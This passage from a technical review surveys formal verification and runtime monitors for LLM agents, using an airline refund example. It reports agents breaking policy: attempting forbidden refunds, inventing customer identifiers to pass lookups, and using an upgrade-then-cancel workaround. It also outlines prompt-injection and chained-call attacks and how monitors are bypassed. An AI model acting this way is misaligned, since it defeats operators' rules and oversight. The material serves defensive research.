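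The researchers tested VeriGuard with four models on a benchmark of attacks on agents, such as malicious instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns. With no defence, about half to two thirds of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler defence in which a language model judged each action directly, but VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the model judge. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 85.1% and 68.3%.

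The proof step may have contributed little to these results. When the researchers added the components one at a time, the first draft of the policy cut the average attack rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and later revisions brought it to zero before formal verification began. The benchmark therefore couldn't measure any further security gain from the proof. The proof could still prevent failures that the benchmark doesn't contain, because it also covers inputs that no test or attack tried.

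The system's response to a violation affected the results more. When it only told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. Stopping the offending tool call without an explanation blocked every attack, but agents then completed only 44.6% of their tasks. Doing both also blocked every attack, and agents completed 63.3% of their tasks.

For the airline, VeriGuard could prove that a policy function never allows a cancellation when its input `flown` is true. But a language model supplies that input, and if the value is wrong, the function can still allow a cancellation for a customer who has flown one leg. A model also writes the pre- and postconditions, and the researchers acknowledge that the user has to check them by hand.

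### Searching existing code for bugs

Most airlines run code that nobody has verified, and proving all of it would cost too much. An alternative is to use the same techniques to look for violations. On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services announced Project Code Confidence, or Project C2. According to CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference*, a developer supplies a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for. AWS claims to have found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects and is opening the service to a wider but still limited group.

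UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* reports that the service combines language models with automated reasoning, and that the bugs it finds include *race conditions*. These are errors in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. For example, two servers might handle the same refund request at once, both find it unpaid, and both pay it. Tests often miss such errors because they appear only with specific timing. Neither report gives the number of false alarms or explains the method in detail, so the figure of 800 is hard to interpret. A search that finds no bugs doesn't prove that the code is correct.

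A test by Anthropic suggests that such tools most need a statement of the rule the code is supposed to obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in open-source software. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input that gave different results before and after the official fix. When the model reasoned through informal correctness proofs, which no kernel checked, it found 8 bugs from the code alone and all 21 when the researchers also told it the rule. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

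Part of that gain comes from a hint about where to look, since each rule was one that the bug broke. But the gain also fits the results on verified code, where writing down the right condition is often the hard part. The model did worse with symbolic execution, a more formal method that represents inputs by symbols and explores the paths a program can take. Symbolic execution found no bugs from the code alone, and with the rules the engine confirmed only 2 of the 13 bugs that the model had identified while reading the code.

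### What is practical to prove

The best candidates for proof are properties that are short to state and depend only on the code. For example, a proof can show that a refund never exceeds the payment, that a sorted list contains the same bookings as the original, that a program never reads outside an array, or that two versions of a function always return the same result. Such proofs can extend to large systems, and Silva and colleagues cite an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library. Those projects required much expert work, some of which agents can now do.

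Proving a property that involves the outside world requires assumptions about that world. To prove that each customer receives exactly one refund, the airline must specify what happens if a server crashes halfway through and how the bank treats a repeated request. If the bank behaves differently, the proof no longer applies. Speed is difficult to prove for a similar reason. A proof can show that a program takes at most a certain number of steps, but the time in seconds also depends on the machine and everything else running on it.

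No proof can establish that software meets its users' needs, because nobody can write those needs down completely. The airline could prove that its refund page always shows the correct amount. It would still have to watch customers use the page to learn whether they can find the button, and ask them whether they wanted a refund or a seat on the next flight.

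## Blocking tool calls that break a rule

An agent can call a refund function for the wrong customer even if a proof shows that the function never pays out too much. To prevent that, the airline can put a runtime monitor between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor checks it against the rules and the trace, then allows it, blocks it, or escalates it by holding it until an employee decides. If the call runs, the monitor adds the call and its result to the trace.

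The monitor has to run outside the agent. A persistent customer may persuade a language model to ignore a rule in its prompt, but her messages can't change how a separate program compares two numbers. This protection fails if the agent can reach the tools another way. For example, an agent that has the password to the payment system can pay a refund without going through the monitor, so only the monitor should have the password.

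### A limit that no single call exceeds

Suppose the airline limits refunds to $1,000 per call, and the agent proposes refunds of $400, $450 and $200 to the same customer on one day. Each refund is below the limit, so a monitor that looks at single calls allows all three and the customer receives $1,050. To enforce a limit of $1,000 per day, the monitor needs the trace. It allows a refund of amount $a$ only if

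$$a + \sum_{r\, \in\, \text{paid today}} \text{amount}(r) \le 1000$$

| Proposed refund | Already paid that day | Total if the call runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| $450 | $400 | $850 | Allow |
| $200 | $850 | $1,050 | Block |

The monitor would still allow $150, which brings the total to exactly $1,000.

The airline has to decide which refunds to include in the sum, and failed payments shouldn't count. The trace must cover all of the customer's conversations, or she could get around the limit by opening a new chat for each refund. The monitor must handle refunds to the same customer one at a time, or two simultaneous refunds of $600 could both pass.

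Attackers can bypass rules that apply only to single calls. *STAC* is a set of attacks that chain together calls that are harmless individually but cause harm in combination. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 90% for these attacks.

### An ordering rule as a state machine

For a rule about order, such as "verify identity before any refund", the monitor can keep a *state*, which summarizes everything in the trace that matters to the rule, instead of rereading the whole trace at every call. This rule needs only two states. The monitor starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" when an identity check succeeds. No other call changes the state. The monitor blocks refunds in the first state and allows them in the second.

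| Event | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up booking b7 | Unverified | Allow | Unverified |
| The agent proposes a refund on b7 | Unverified | Block | Unverified |
| The agent checks the customer's identity, and the details don't match | Unverified | Allow | Unverified |
| The agent checks again, and the details match | Unverified | Allow | Verified |
| The agent proposes the refund again | Verified | Allow | Verified |

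The monitor waits for the result of the identity check before it changes state. If it changed state when the agent called the tool, even a failed check would unlock refunds.

This machine would still let a customer verify her own identity and then ask for a refund on a stranger's booking. The monitor therefore needs a separate state for each customer and has to look up who owns the booking. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the same condition in a rule for an online shop, which requires the customer whose identity the agent confirmed to own the order. To show why the shop needs the rule, the paper describes a test in which a language model acting as guard let an agent disclose an order's details before the agent had confirmed who was asking.

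### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties if it can only watch an execution and stop it, without knowing what would come next.

To see why, suppose a monitor enforces some property. It must stop every violating trace after a finite number of events. If a continuation from that point could still have satisfied the property, the monitor would have cut off a permitted trace. So no continuation can satisfy the property, which makes it a safety property by definition. Conversely, every violation of a safety property has a first event after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The monitor can stop the agent just before that event if it can compute whether the next event is the one.

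The rule "after a cancellation, eventually notify the customer" is a liveness property, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that the notice never goes out.

As with late refunds, a deadline makes the violation detectable. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes monitors inside an operating system. They combine state machines for safety rules with state machines for "bounded response" rules, which require one event to follow another within a time limit. If the agent has ten minutes to send the notice, the airline's monitor can alert an employee after nine. The airline can also block the call that closes the conversation until the agent has sent the notice. That rule is a safety property, but an agent that never tries to close the conversation can still leave the customer waiting.

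Otherwise the monitor must be able to take actions itself. An *edit automaton* is a monitor that can suppress actions and insert new ones, and *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that such monitors can also enforce some liveness properties. The airline's monitor could send a standard notice itself whenever a cancellation succeeds, though it would still depend on the email system to deliver the notice.

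Researchers usually require a monitor that edits traces to produce only valid ones and to leave already valid traces unchanged. But *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) points out that these requirements don't limit how much the monitor may change an invalid trace. If the agent proposes a refund one dollar over the limit, the monitor could meet both requirements by lowering the refund by a dollar or by dropping it altogether.

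The monitor also can't block every event. Suppose the airline wants nobody to fly on a refunded ticket. The monitor may receive the boarding record, but it can't stop a passenger at the gate, so it has to block the refund until the agent has cancelled the ticket.

### AgentSpec, Agent-C and Cedar

Existing systems differ in how developers write the rules and in what the monitor stores. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches each rule to an event, such as a money transfer. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, has a language for writing rules about the order of tool calls. AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, uses the policy language Cedar.

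| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Cedar in AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the check | In the agent framework's control loop | In the loop that generates the model's output | At a gateway between the agent and its tools |
| Access to earlier calls | Through code that the developer writes | Built into the rule language | Only through data supplied with the request |
| Call that no rule mentions | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
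| Response to a violation | Stop, ask the user, run another action or have the model reconsider | Have the model generate another call | Block the call |

In AgentSpec, the daily limit could look like this:

```
rule @daily_refund_limit
trigger Refund
check exceeds_daily_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule is easy to read, but the Python function `exceeds_daily_limit` does the actual check, and the airline has to write and test it. The response `user_inspection` asks the agent's user to approve the action. In a customer-service chat, that user is the customer, who will approve her own refund, so the airline would have to send the question to an employee instead.

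Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and AgentSpec flagged 333 attempts, or 79%. Their headline figure of "over 90%" seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Without those, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364. The researchers then examined the flagged programs and let the 58 harmless ones run.

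A simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions without the rules, depending on the hazard, and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these results show how well rules work against dangers that somebody has anticipated.

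In another test, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules. On cases o1 hadn't seen, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, its rules had 96% precision and 71% recall, so they missed about three in ten hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

In Agent-C, developers can state order directly. `Before` requires an earlier call and `After` a later one. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. Slightly simplified, the identity rule becomes

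$$\forall t:\; \text{refund}_t \rightarrow \exists t' < t:\; \text{verify}_{t'} \wedge \text{success}_{t'} \wedge \text{customer}_{t'} = \text{owner}_t$$

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether at least one continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. It rejects the call if there is none or if Z3 can't determine the answer. This is the same test as in Schneider's argument. For example, if an `After` rule requires a notice to follow a cancellation, Agent-C allows the cancellation because the notice may still follow. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and repeats the check. If the notice is missing, Agent-C ends the run with an error but doesn't send the notice itself.

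After rejecting a tool call, Agent-C has the model try again. If Agent-C has access to the model's probabilities for each next word, it can discard only the faulty part of the call and steer the model away from repeating it. Commercial models don't offer that access, so Agent-C asks them for a whole new call. If the model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message.

Agent-C can also read data that isn't in the trace. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the forbidden refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the call.

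On *τ-bench*, agents with open-weight models had an average conformance score of 37.8% without a guardrail. The score was 73.8% with a language model as guard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have achieved a higher score with it. Agent-C's perfect score is to be expected, because Kamath and colleagues also prove that every run of Agent-C that ends normally satisfies the encoded rules.

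Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks within the rules with Agent-C and 71.8% without it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that blocking calls doesn't have to make agents less useful.

Cedar is simpler. A policy permits or forbids an action by a *principal* (whoever makes the request) on a resource, under stated conditions. The airline might write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
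when { context.identity_verified };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 1000 };
```

*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway blocks any call no policy permits, and that "forbid" always overrides "permit". A customer with a confirmed identity can therefore receive $200 but not $1,200, and a customer whose identity is unconfirmed receives nothing.

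Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. Amazon's announcement of this feature in December 2025 included an example rule that blocks refunds of more than $1,000. Applied to each call separately, that rule would allow the refunds of $400, $450 and $200. Enforcing a daily limit requires another component to track the total and supply it with each request. The value `identity_verified` also has to come from a component that the agent can't influence.

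In return, a program can analyse Cedar policies thoroughly before they take effect. AgentCore warns about policies that would allow or deny every request, and about a "permit" that permits nothing or a "forbid" that forbids nothing. A "permit" for refunds both below $100 and above $500 would trigger such a warning. (AWS has also proved properties of the engine that evaluates Cedar policies.)

### AWS Greenlight

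Somebody still has to write the rules, and a large company may have thousands. AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, uses a language model to draft them. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a team chooses the sources, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before the team accepts a change, it can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. The approved rules run at the AgentCore gateway or in a sandbox called Strands Box, both outside the agent. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check its agents against airline policies.

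ITWeb quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that Greenlight's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is plausible if every call goes through the gateway and the data are right. The claim about misinterpretation goes too far, because a language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents and can misread them. If the model drops the exception for business-class passengers, Greenlight will enforce the wrong rule every time. Replaying old calls would reveal the error only if the log contains a business-class cancellation and somebody notices that the rule blocks it. If the model infers rules from past behaviour, and employees or agents have been ignoring a policy for months, it may also draft their habit as the rule.

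Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. But a monitor stops only errors that break a rule. An agent that books the customer onto the wrong flight may have broken none. And when the monitor does block a call, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish.

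Help Net Security and ITWeb report no measurements of Greenlight, and the customers they name describe only plans. For now, the evidence for the service consists of AWS's own account and any inferences drawn from similar systems.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that blocking bad tool calls can do surprisingly little to help agents complete their tasks. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated conversations on *τ-bench*. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject a call before it ran. The third gave the verifier explicit policy rules, but the verifier was still a prompted language model rather than a formal checker.

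A task counted as safely completed if the final database was correct and an audit found no invented identifiers and no changes made before an identity check or without the customer's confirmation. The verifier intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls that GPT-OSS-20B made in the retail tasks. However, fewer than 5% of tasks were safely completed in most settings.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Safely completed, verifier with policy |
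|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completions were just as rare or rarer without the verifier, so it didn't cause these low rates. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although the planner used some of the extra tokens.

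Most of the unsafe completions involved invented identifiers, which the audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one such conversation, run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted it, and the agent completed the task. A verifier might well have approved this lookup too, since its prompt told it to approve all tools that search for a customer. The 94.1% figure therefore probably covers only the violations that the verifier's instructions let it recognize. The paper also describes that figure inconsistently, as a share of proposed calls in one place and of conversations in another.

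Sah and colleagues' other explanation is that agents rarely recover from a rejection. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. More attempts wouldn't have helped much. The system let the last proposal run after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 conversations, and the verifier gave the same reason each time.

An agent can still recover after a call is blocked. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The agent was about to issue it, but the verifier blocked the call because the booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The agent explained the policy, kept to it when the customer insisted, and transferred her to a human, which was the correct outcome.

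The evidence that rejections make agents fail is weaker than it looks, because the models mostly failed even without them. Across the two designs with a verifier, 18.7% of conversations with rejections but no tool errors succeeded, compared with 21.3% of conversations with neither. The near-zero recovery rate the study reports for GPT-OSS-20B after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

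Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding comes from a single, unreplicated study, and they give it their lowest rating for certainty. The results with Agent-C also suggest that it doesn't hold generally. On the same benchmark, with stronger models and deterministic rules, enforcement slightly *raised* the share of tasks that agents completed within the policy, and FORGE's Datalog rules had a similar effect on the successor benchmark. The models, rules and scoring all differ, so we can't tell which of them explains the different results. Still, the "tax" seems to depend heavily on how capable the agent is and how well the monitor's rules cover the agent's shortcuts.

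A deterministic rule could close the largest gap in the study. Sah and colleagues propose that a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. For an airline, the program must also accept identifiers from the customer's messages, or the agent could never make its first lookup. The program would then block "John Doe", because neither the customer nor any tool had supplied that name. It would not detect a customer who gives somebody else's details.

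Sah and colleagues also suggest that the verifier propose a safe next step when it rejects a call. "Blocked: confirm the customer's identity first" is more useful to an agent than "Blocked". But no message helps if an earlier, permitted call has left the agent with no permitted way to finish, for example if it cancelled a flight that it now can't replace. To avoid such dead ends, He and colleagues verify the whole plan before any call runs.

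## Verifying a whole plan before it runs

A monitor that checks one call at a time can approve the first half of a task and then block the second. This happened to the customer who wanted to swap flights but had no card in her profile. If the agent writes out its plan first, a verifier can check both halves together before any tool runs.

A plan contains branches for results that the agent doesn't have yet, such as "if the card is in the profile, book the flight, otherwise tell the customer". A monitor checks only the branch that the agent takes, whereas a plan verifier can examine all of them together and find cases where no branch applies. The verifier can also enforce requirements about later steps. If the airline requires a notice after every cancellation, it rejects any plan with a branch that cancels and sends no notice. A monitor would detect the missing notice only when the agent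 tried to finish, after it had already cancelled the booking.

### A plan made of states and guards

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, combines plan verification with a runtime monitor. For each set of tools and policies, a language model first drafts formulas for the policy and a contract for each tool, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. People then correct the drafts. This setup took a few hours for the airline policy and produced 24 formulas.

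The agent then writes a plan for the customer's request in a small language that resembles Python. The plan consists of *states*, which are stages of the procedure, and *transitions* between them, each of which makes at most one tool call. A *guard* is a condition on the data collected so far that determines which transition the agent may take. He and colleagues use a faulty cancellation plan as their example, simplified here:

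```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)                 then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.created, now)  then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                         then DO_CANCEL
              else                                 then NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)             then DONE
```

The plan ends at either `DONE` or `NOT_PERMITTED`. It tests the 24-hour rule, but it never calls `No-Flown`, the tool that returns "true" if the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip.

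For each state $s$, the verifier builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes every combination of values with which the plan could arrive there. A transition from $s$ to $s'$ with guard $g$ contributes

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \wedge \text{(what the action guarantees)}$$

to $\Sigma(s')$. A tool call guarantees its postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their contributions with "or". In the example, $\Sigma(\text{CHECK\_RULES})$ contains the postconditions of the lookup and the time calculation, and $\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL})$ adds $\text{hrs} \le 24$. Neither formula establishes that the trip is unflown.

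### Checking contracts, progress and policy

Soteria checks three properties of each plan by turning them into formulas for Dafny to prove.

The first is that every tool call meets its precondition $P$, so $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \rightarrow P$ must hold. Suppose the refund tool requires a positive amount, and a plan subtracts a cancellation fee from the fare before calling it. With a $60 fee and a $50 fare, the amount would be negative, so Dafny rejects the plan unless a guard tests the amount first or the contracts rule out such a fee.

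The plan must also be able to progress to an end. Each state before the end has to be reachable, which means that some values satisfy $\Sigma(s)$. If the transitions out of a state have guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$, those guards must cover every case:

$$\Sigma(s) \rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$$

In the example, "hrs ≤ 24" and "else" cover every case. If the agent had written "hrs < 24" and "hrs > 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither condition, so the plan could not continue.

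But stopping early counts as progress. A plan that cancels the old flight, finds that the card is missing and stops would pass this check. To rule it out, the airline has to add a requirement, such as that a swap never ends with the old booking cancelled and no new one made. The agent would then have to test the card before cancelling anything, and the safest plan would also book the new flight first.

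The last check is that every possible run follows the policy. For this, the verifier adds bookkeeping that exists only during verification: a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions, and a record of which tools' results each variable depends on. The last of these makes it possible to check that a refund amount comes from a booking lookup. With $C$ for the log of cancellations and $N$ for the log of flown-segment checks, the rule about flown segments becomes

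$$\forall i < |C|\;\; \exists j < |N|.\;\; N_j.\text{step} < C_i.\text{step} \,\wedge\, N_j.\text{rid} = C_i.\text{rid} \,\wedge\, N_j.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

The rule must hold wherever the plan can end. At `NOT_PERMITTED`, both logs are empty, so the rule holds. At `DONE`, $C$ has one entry and $N$ has none, so no suitable $j$ exists. Dafny therefore can't prove the formula, and Soteria rejects the plan.

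### Repairing the cancellation plan

Soteria tells the agent which rule failed, and the agent revises the plan. In the main tests it had up to eight retries. The repair adds a state after the lookup and changes a guard:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = No-Flown(rid)       then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_RULES:  if ok and hrs <= 24      then DO_CANCEL
```

Adding only the call wouldn't be enough, because the tool might return "false" and the formula requires "true". With `ok` in the guard, $\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL})$ includes the fact that the check succeeded.

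The repaired plan still refuses a business-class passenger who booked last week, although the policy allows her to cancel. The cancellation formulas can't detect this because they restrict which cancellations a plan may make but never require one. A plan that refused every customer would also satisfy them, like the refund function that always returned zero. He et al. also show a longer version of the faulty plan that includes business class and insurance. It omits the case where the airline cancelled the flight, but the only error they report is again the missing flown-segment check.

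Some steps need judgement, such as choosing a flight. A plan can leave such a step to a language model and attach a condition to the answer, for example that every selected flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds. Soteria tests it when the plan runs, but nothing checks whether the chosen flight is the best one.

During the run, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. In the usual mode, the agent may depart from the plan, and the monitor checks each call against the formulas. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan. In one strict-mode example, the agent tries to cancel a booking right after the lookup. Soteria blocks the call and lists the available actions. The agent then checks for flown segments, finds that the booking is 12 hours old and cancels it. Strict mode would also block a harmless lookup of a second booking that the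 customer had asked about.

### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents, and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with three guardrails: AgentSpec, a second runtime monitor, and a language-model judge. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking any formalized rules. For each model, the table gives the success rates of Soteria and the best alternative.

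| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

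Soteria had no violations with any model. The best result for an alternative was 93% of tasks without a violation.

Some of the gain has little to do with safety. In the retail tasks that required a change to an order, unguarded Opus called the right tool only 57% of the time, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human instead. In one of these, it looked up everything it needed for an exchange before transferring the customer. With a plan that named the next step, the same model completed the exchange.

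Reusable *sub-plans* made planning easier. The airline can verify a cancellation procedure once, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool, relying only on its contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8 and raised the number that passed verification within the retry limit from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which are easier to fix than rule violations.

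The cost depends on how often the agent has to plan. In a conversation, it writes a new plan at each turn, so with Opus the average cost rose from $0.32 unguarded to $0.80 for an airline task, and from $0.37 to $0.64 for a retail task. With Gemini, the cost of an airline task rose almost sevenfold, from $0.02 to $0.13. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

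### How much the plan contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
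| The same with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. An agent can ignore a verified plan, and Soteria uses a partly verified plan if it runs out of retries. Most of the improvement came from adding the monitor.

The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan. AgentSpec is the closest substitute, and it reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini. The comparison suggests that the plan helps the agent recover from blocked calls, but the two monitors aren't equivalent because AgentSpec didn't enforce all the rules. Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec was also small when He and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4-mini test five times with three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

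### What "no violations" covers

Zero violations is the expected result, since the monitor enforces the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations. The tasks used to test those formulas also helped He and colleagues correct them during their audit, so new tasks could expose more gaps.

The published formulas have some gaps. The cancellation formula accepts any insured customer, but the policy also requires a reason that the insurance covers. An agent that let an insured customer cancel because their plans had changed would break the policy without the check recording a violation. The compensation formula allows either $100 or $50 per passenger regardless of what went wrong, so three passengers on a delayed flight could receive $300 instead of $150. No formula requires the customer's confirmation, which appears in the conversation and not in the tool calls.

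An unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit. Another gap is that their formulas seem to accept this workaround if the agent looks up the booking again after the upgrade and checks for flown segments. The benchmark's own test of the final database should catch some of these errors, so the success rate is more informative than the violation count.

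A different problem with the success rates is that the unguarded agents performed unusually badly. Unguarded Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks even when violations were ignored, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* leaderboard lists the same model at 91.9%. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, but Opus 4.6 defaults to high, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They also used the same model to play the customer. The leaderboard doesn't count policy violations, and its set-up may differ in other ways. Still, Soteria's 90.4% looks more like what Opus can already do at higher effort, with rules enforced, than a new level of ability. It would be useful to repeat the experiment at high effort.

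On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of 43 tasks (30.2%) without Soteria, but broke a rule in 8 of them. With Soteria, it completed 8 (18.6%) and broke no rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rules. One forbids deleting resources in a live system, and most people would accept fewer completed tasks to enforce it. Another requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and a user might prefer a correct file that the agent didn't read back to no file.

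### Model checking and why states multiply

Soteria uses formulas to reason about many values at once, whereas *model checking* traditionally explores a system's possible states one by one. The checker starts from the initial state, adds every state that one step can reach, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If it reaches a forbidden state, the path to that state is a counterexample. If the number of states is finite and the checker finds no forbidden state, no run of the modelled system can reach one.

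A state here includes all the data that can affect what happens next, as well as the current step. Suppose the airline has a 12-step cancellation workflow. A booking may be flown or unflown, cancelled by the airline or not, in one of three cabins, and insured or uninsured, and the customer may give one of four kinds of reason. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 96$ combinations. If the model also records the booking's age in minutes for up to a week, there are

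$$12 \times 96 \times 10{,}080 \approx 11.6 \text{ million}$$

states. A second booking in the same conversation multiplies this by almost another million. This growth is known as *state explosion*, and it also occurs when several agents work at once, because the checker has to consider every combination of their positions.

The usual remedy is to keep only the distinctions that the rules depend on. The cancellation rule depends only on whether the booking is more than 24 hours old, so two values can replace the 10,080 booking ages, which leaves 2,304 states. If another rule used a 48-hour limit, the model would need three values. Soteria's formula $\text{hrs} \le 24$ similarly covers every permitted age without listing each one.

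### Checking the developer's workflow

Some agents follow a workflow that a developer fixed in advance. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this workflow as a graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks. The nodes are steps such as model calls, tool calls and human approvals, and the edges show which step can follow which.

Many errors are visible in the graph alone. In one example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal. The developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so those replies never go out. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path to it. To check that every path to a refund tool goes through human approval, Agentproof removes all the approval steps from the graph and tests whether any path to the tool remains.

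Agentproof turns each rule about order into a state machine, like the one for identity checks, and explores every pair of workflow step and machine state. A 12-step workflow and a two-state rule have at most 24 pairs. Combining rules into one machine multiplies their numbers of states, so ten three-state rules could produce $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ machine states. If all ten rules must hold, the airline can avoid this growth by checking each one separately.

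Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in 5 workflows and found that 10 had no human approval step. The test shows that the tool can find such errors, but doesn't measure how common they are in real systems. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

Agentproof ignores the conditions on branches, so it can report paths that can't occur. Suppose a workflow skips approval for refunds up to $100 and later has a special step for refunds over $500. Agentproof would report a path that skips approval and reaches the special step, though no single refund could do both. Soteria includes the branch conditions in its formulas, so it would exclude that path. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often such false alarms occur.

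The tool can also miss errors. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it recognizes an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so a model call named `humanize_reply` could count as human approval. Its rule "after $a$, eventually $b$" fails only if $a$ happens a second time before $b$, so a workflow that cancels one booking and never sends the notice would pass. One example policy is meant to ensure that somebody approves each software deployment, but it requires the approval *after* the deployment because the rule language has no operator for referring to earlier steps.

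### Letting users set the rules
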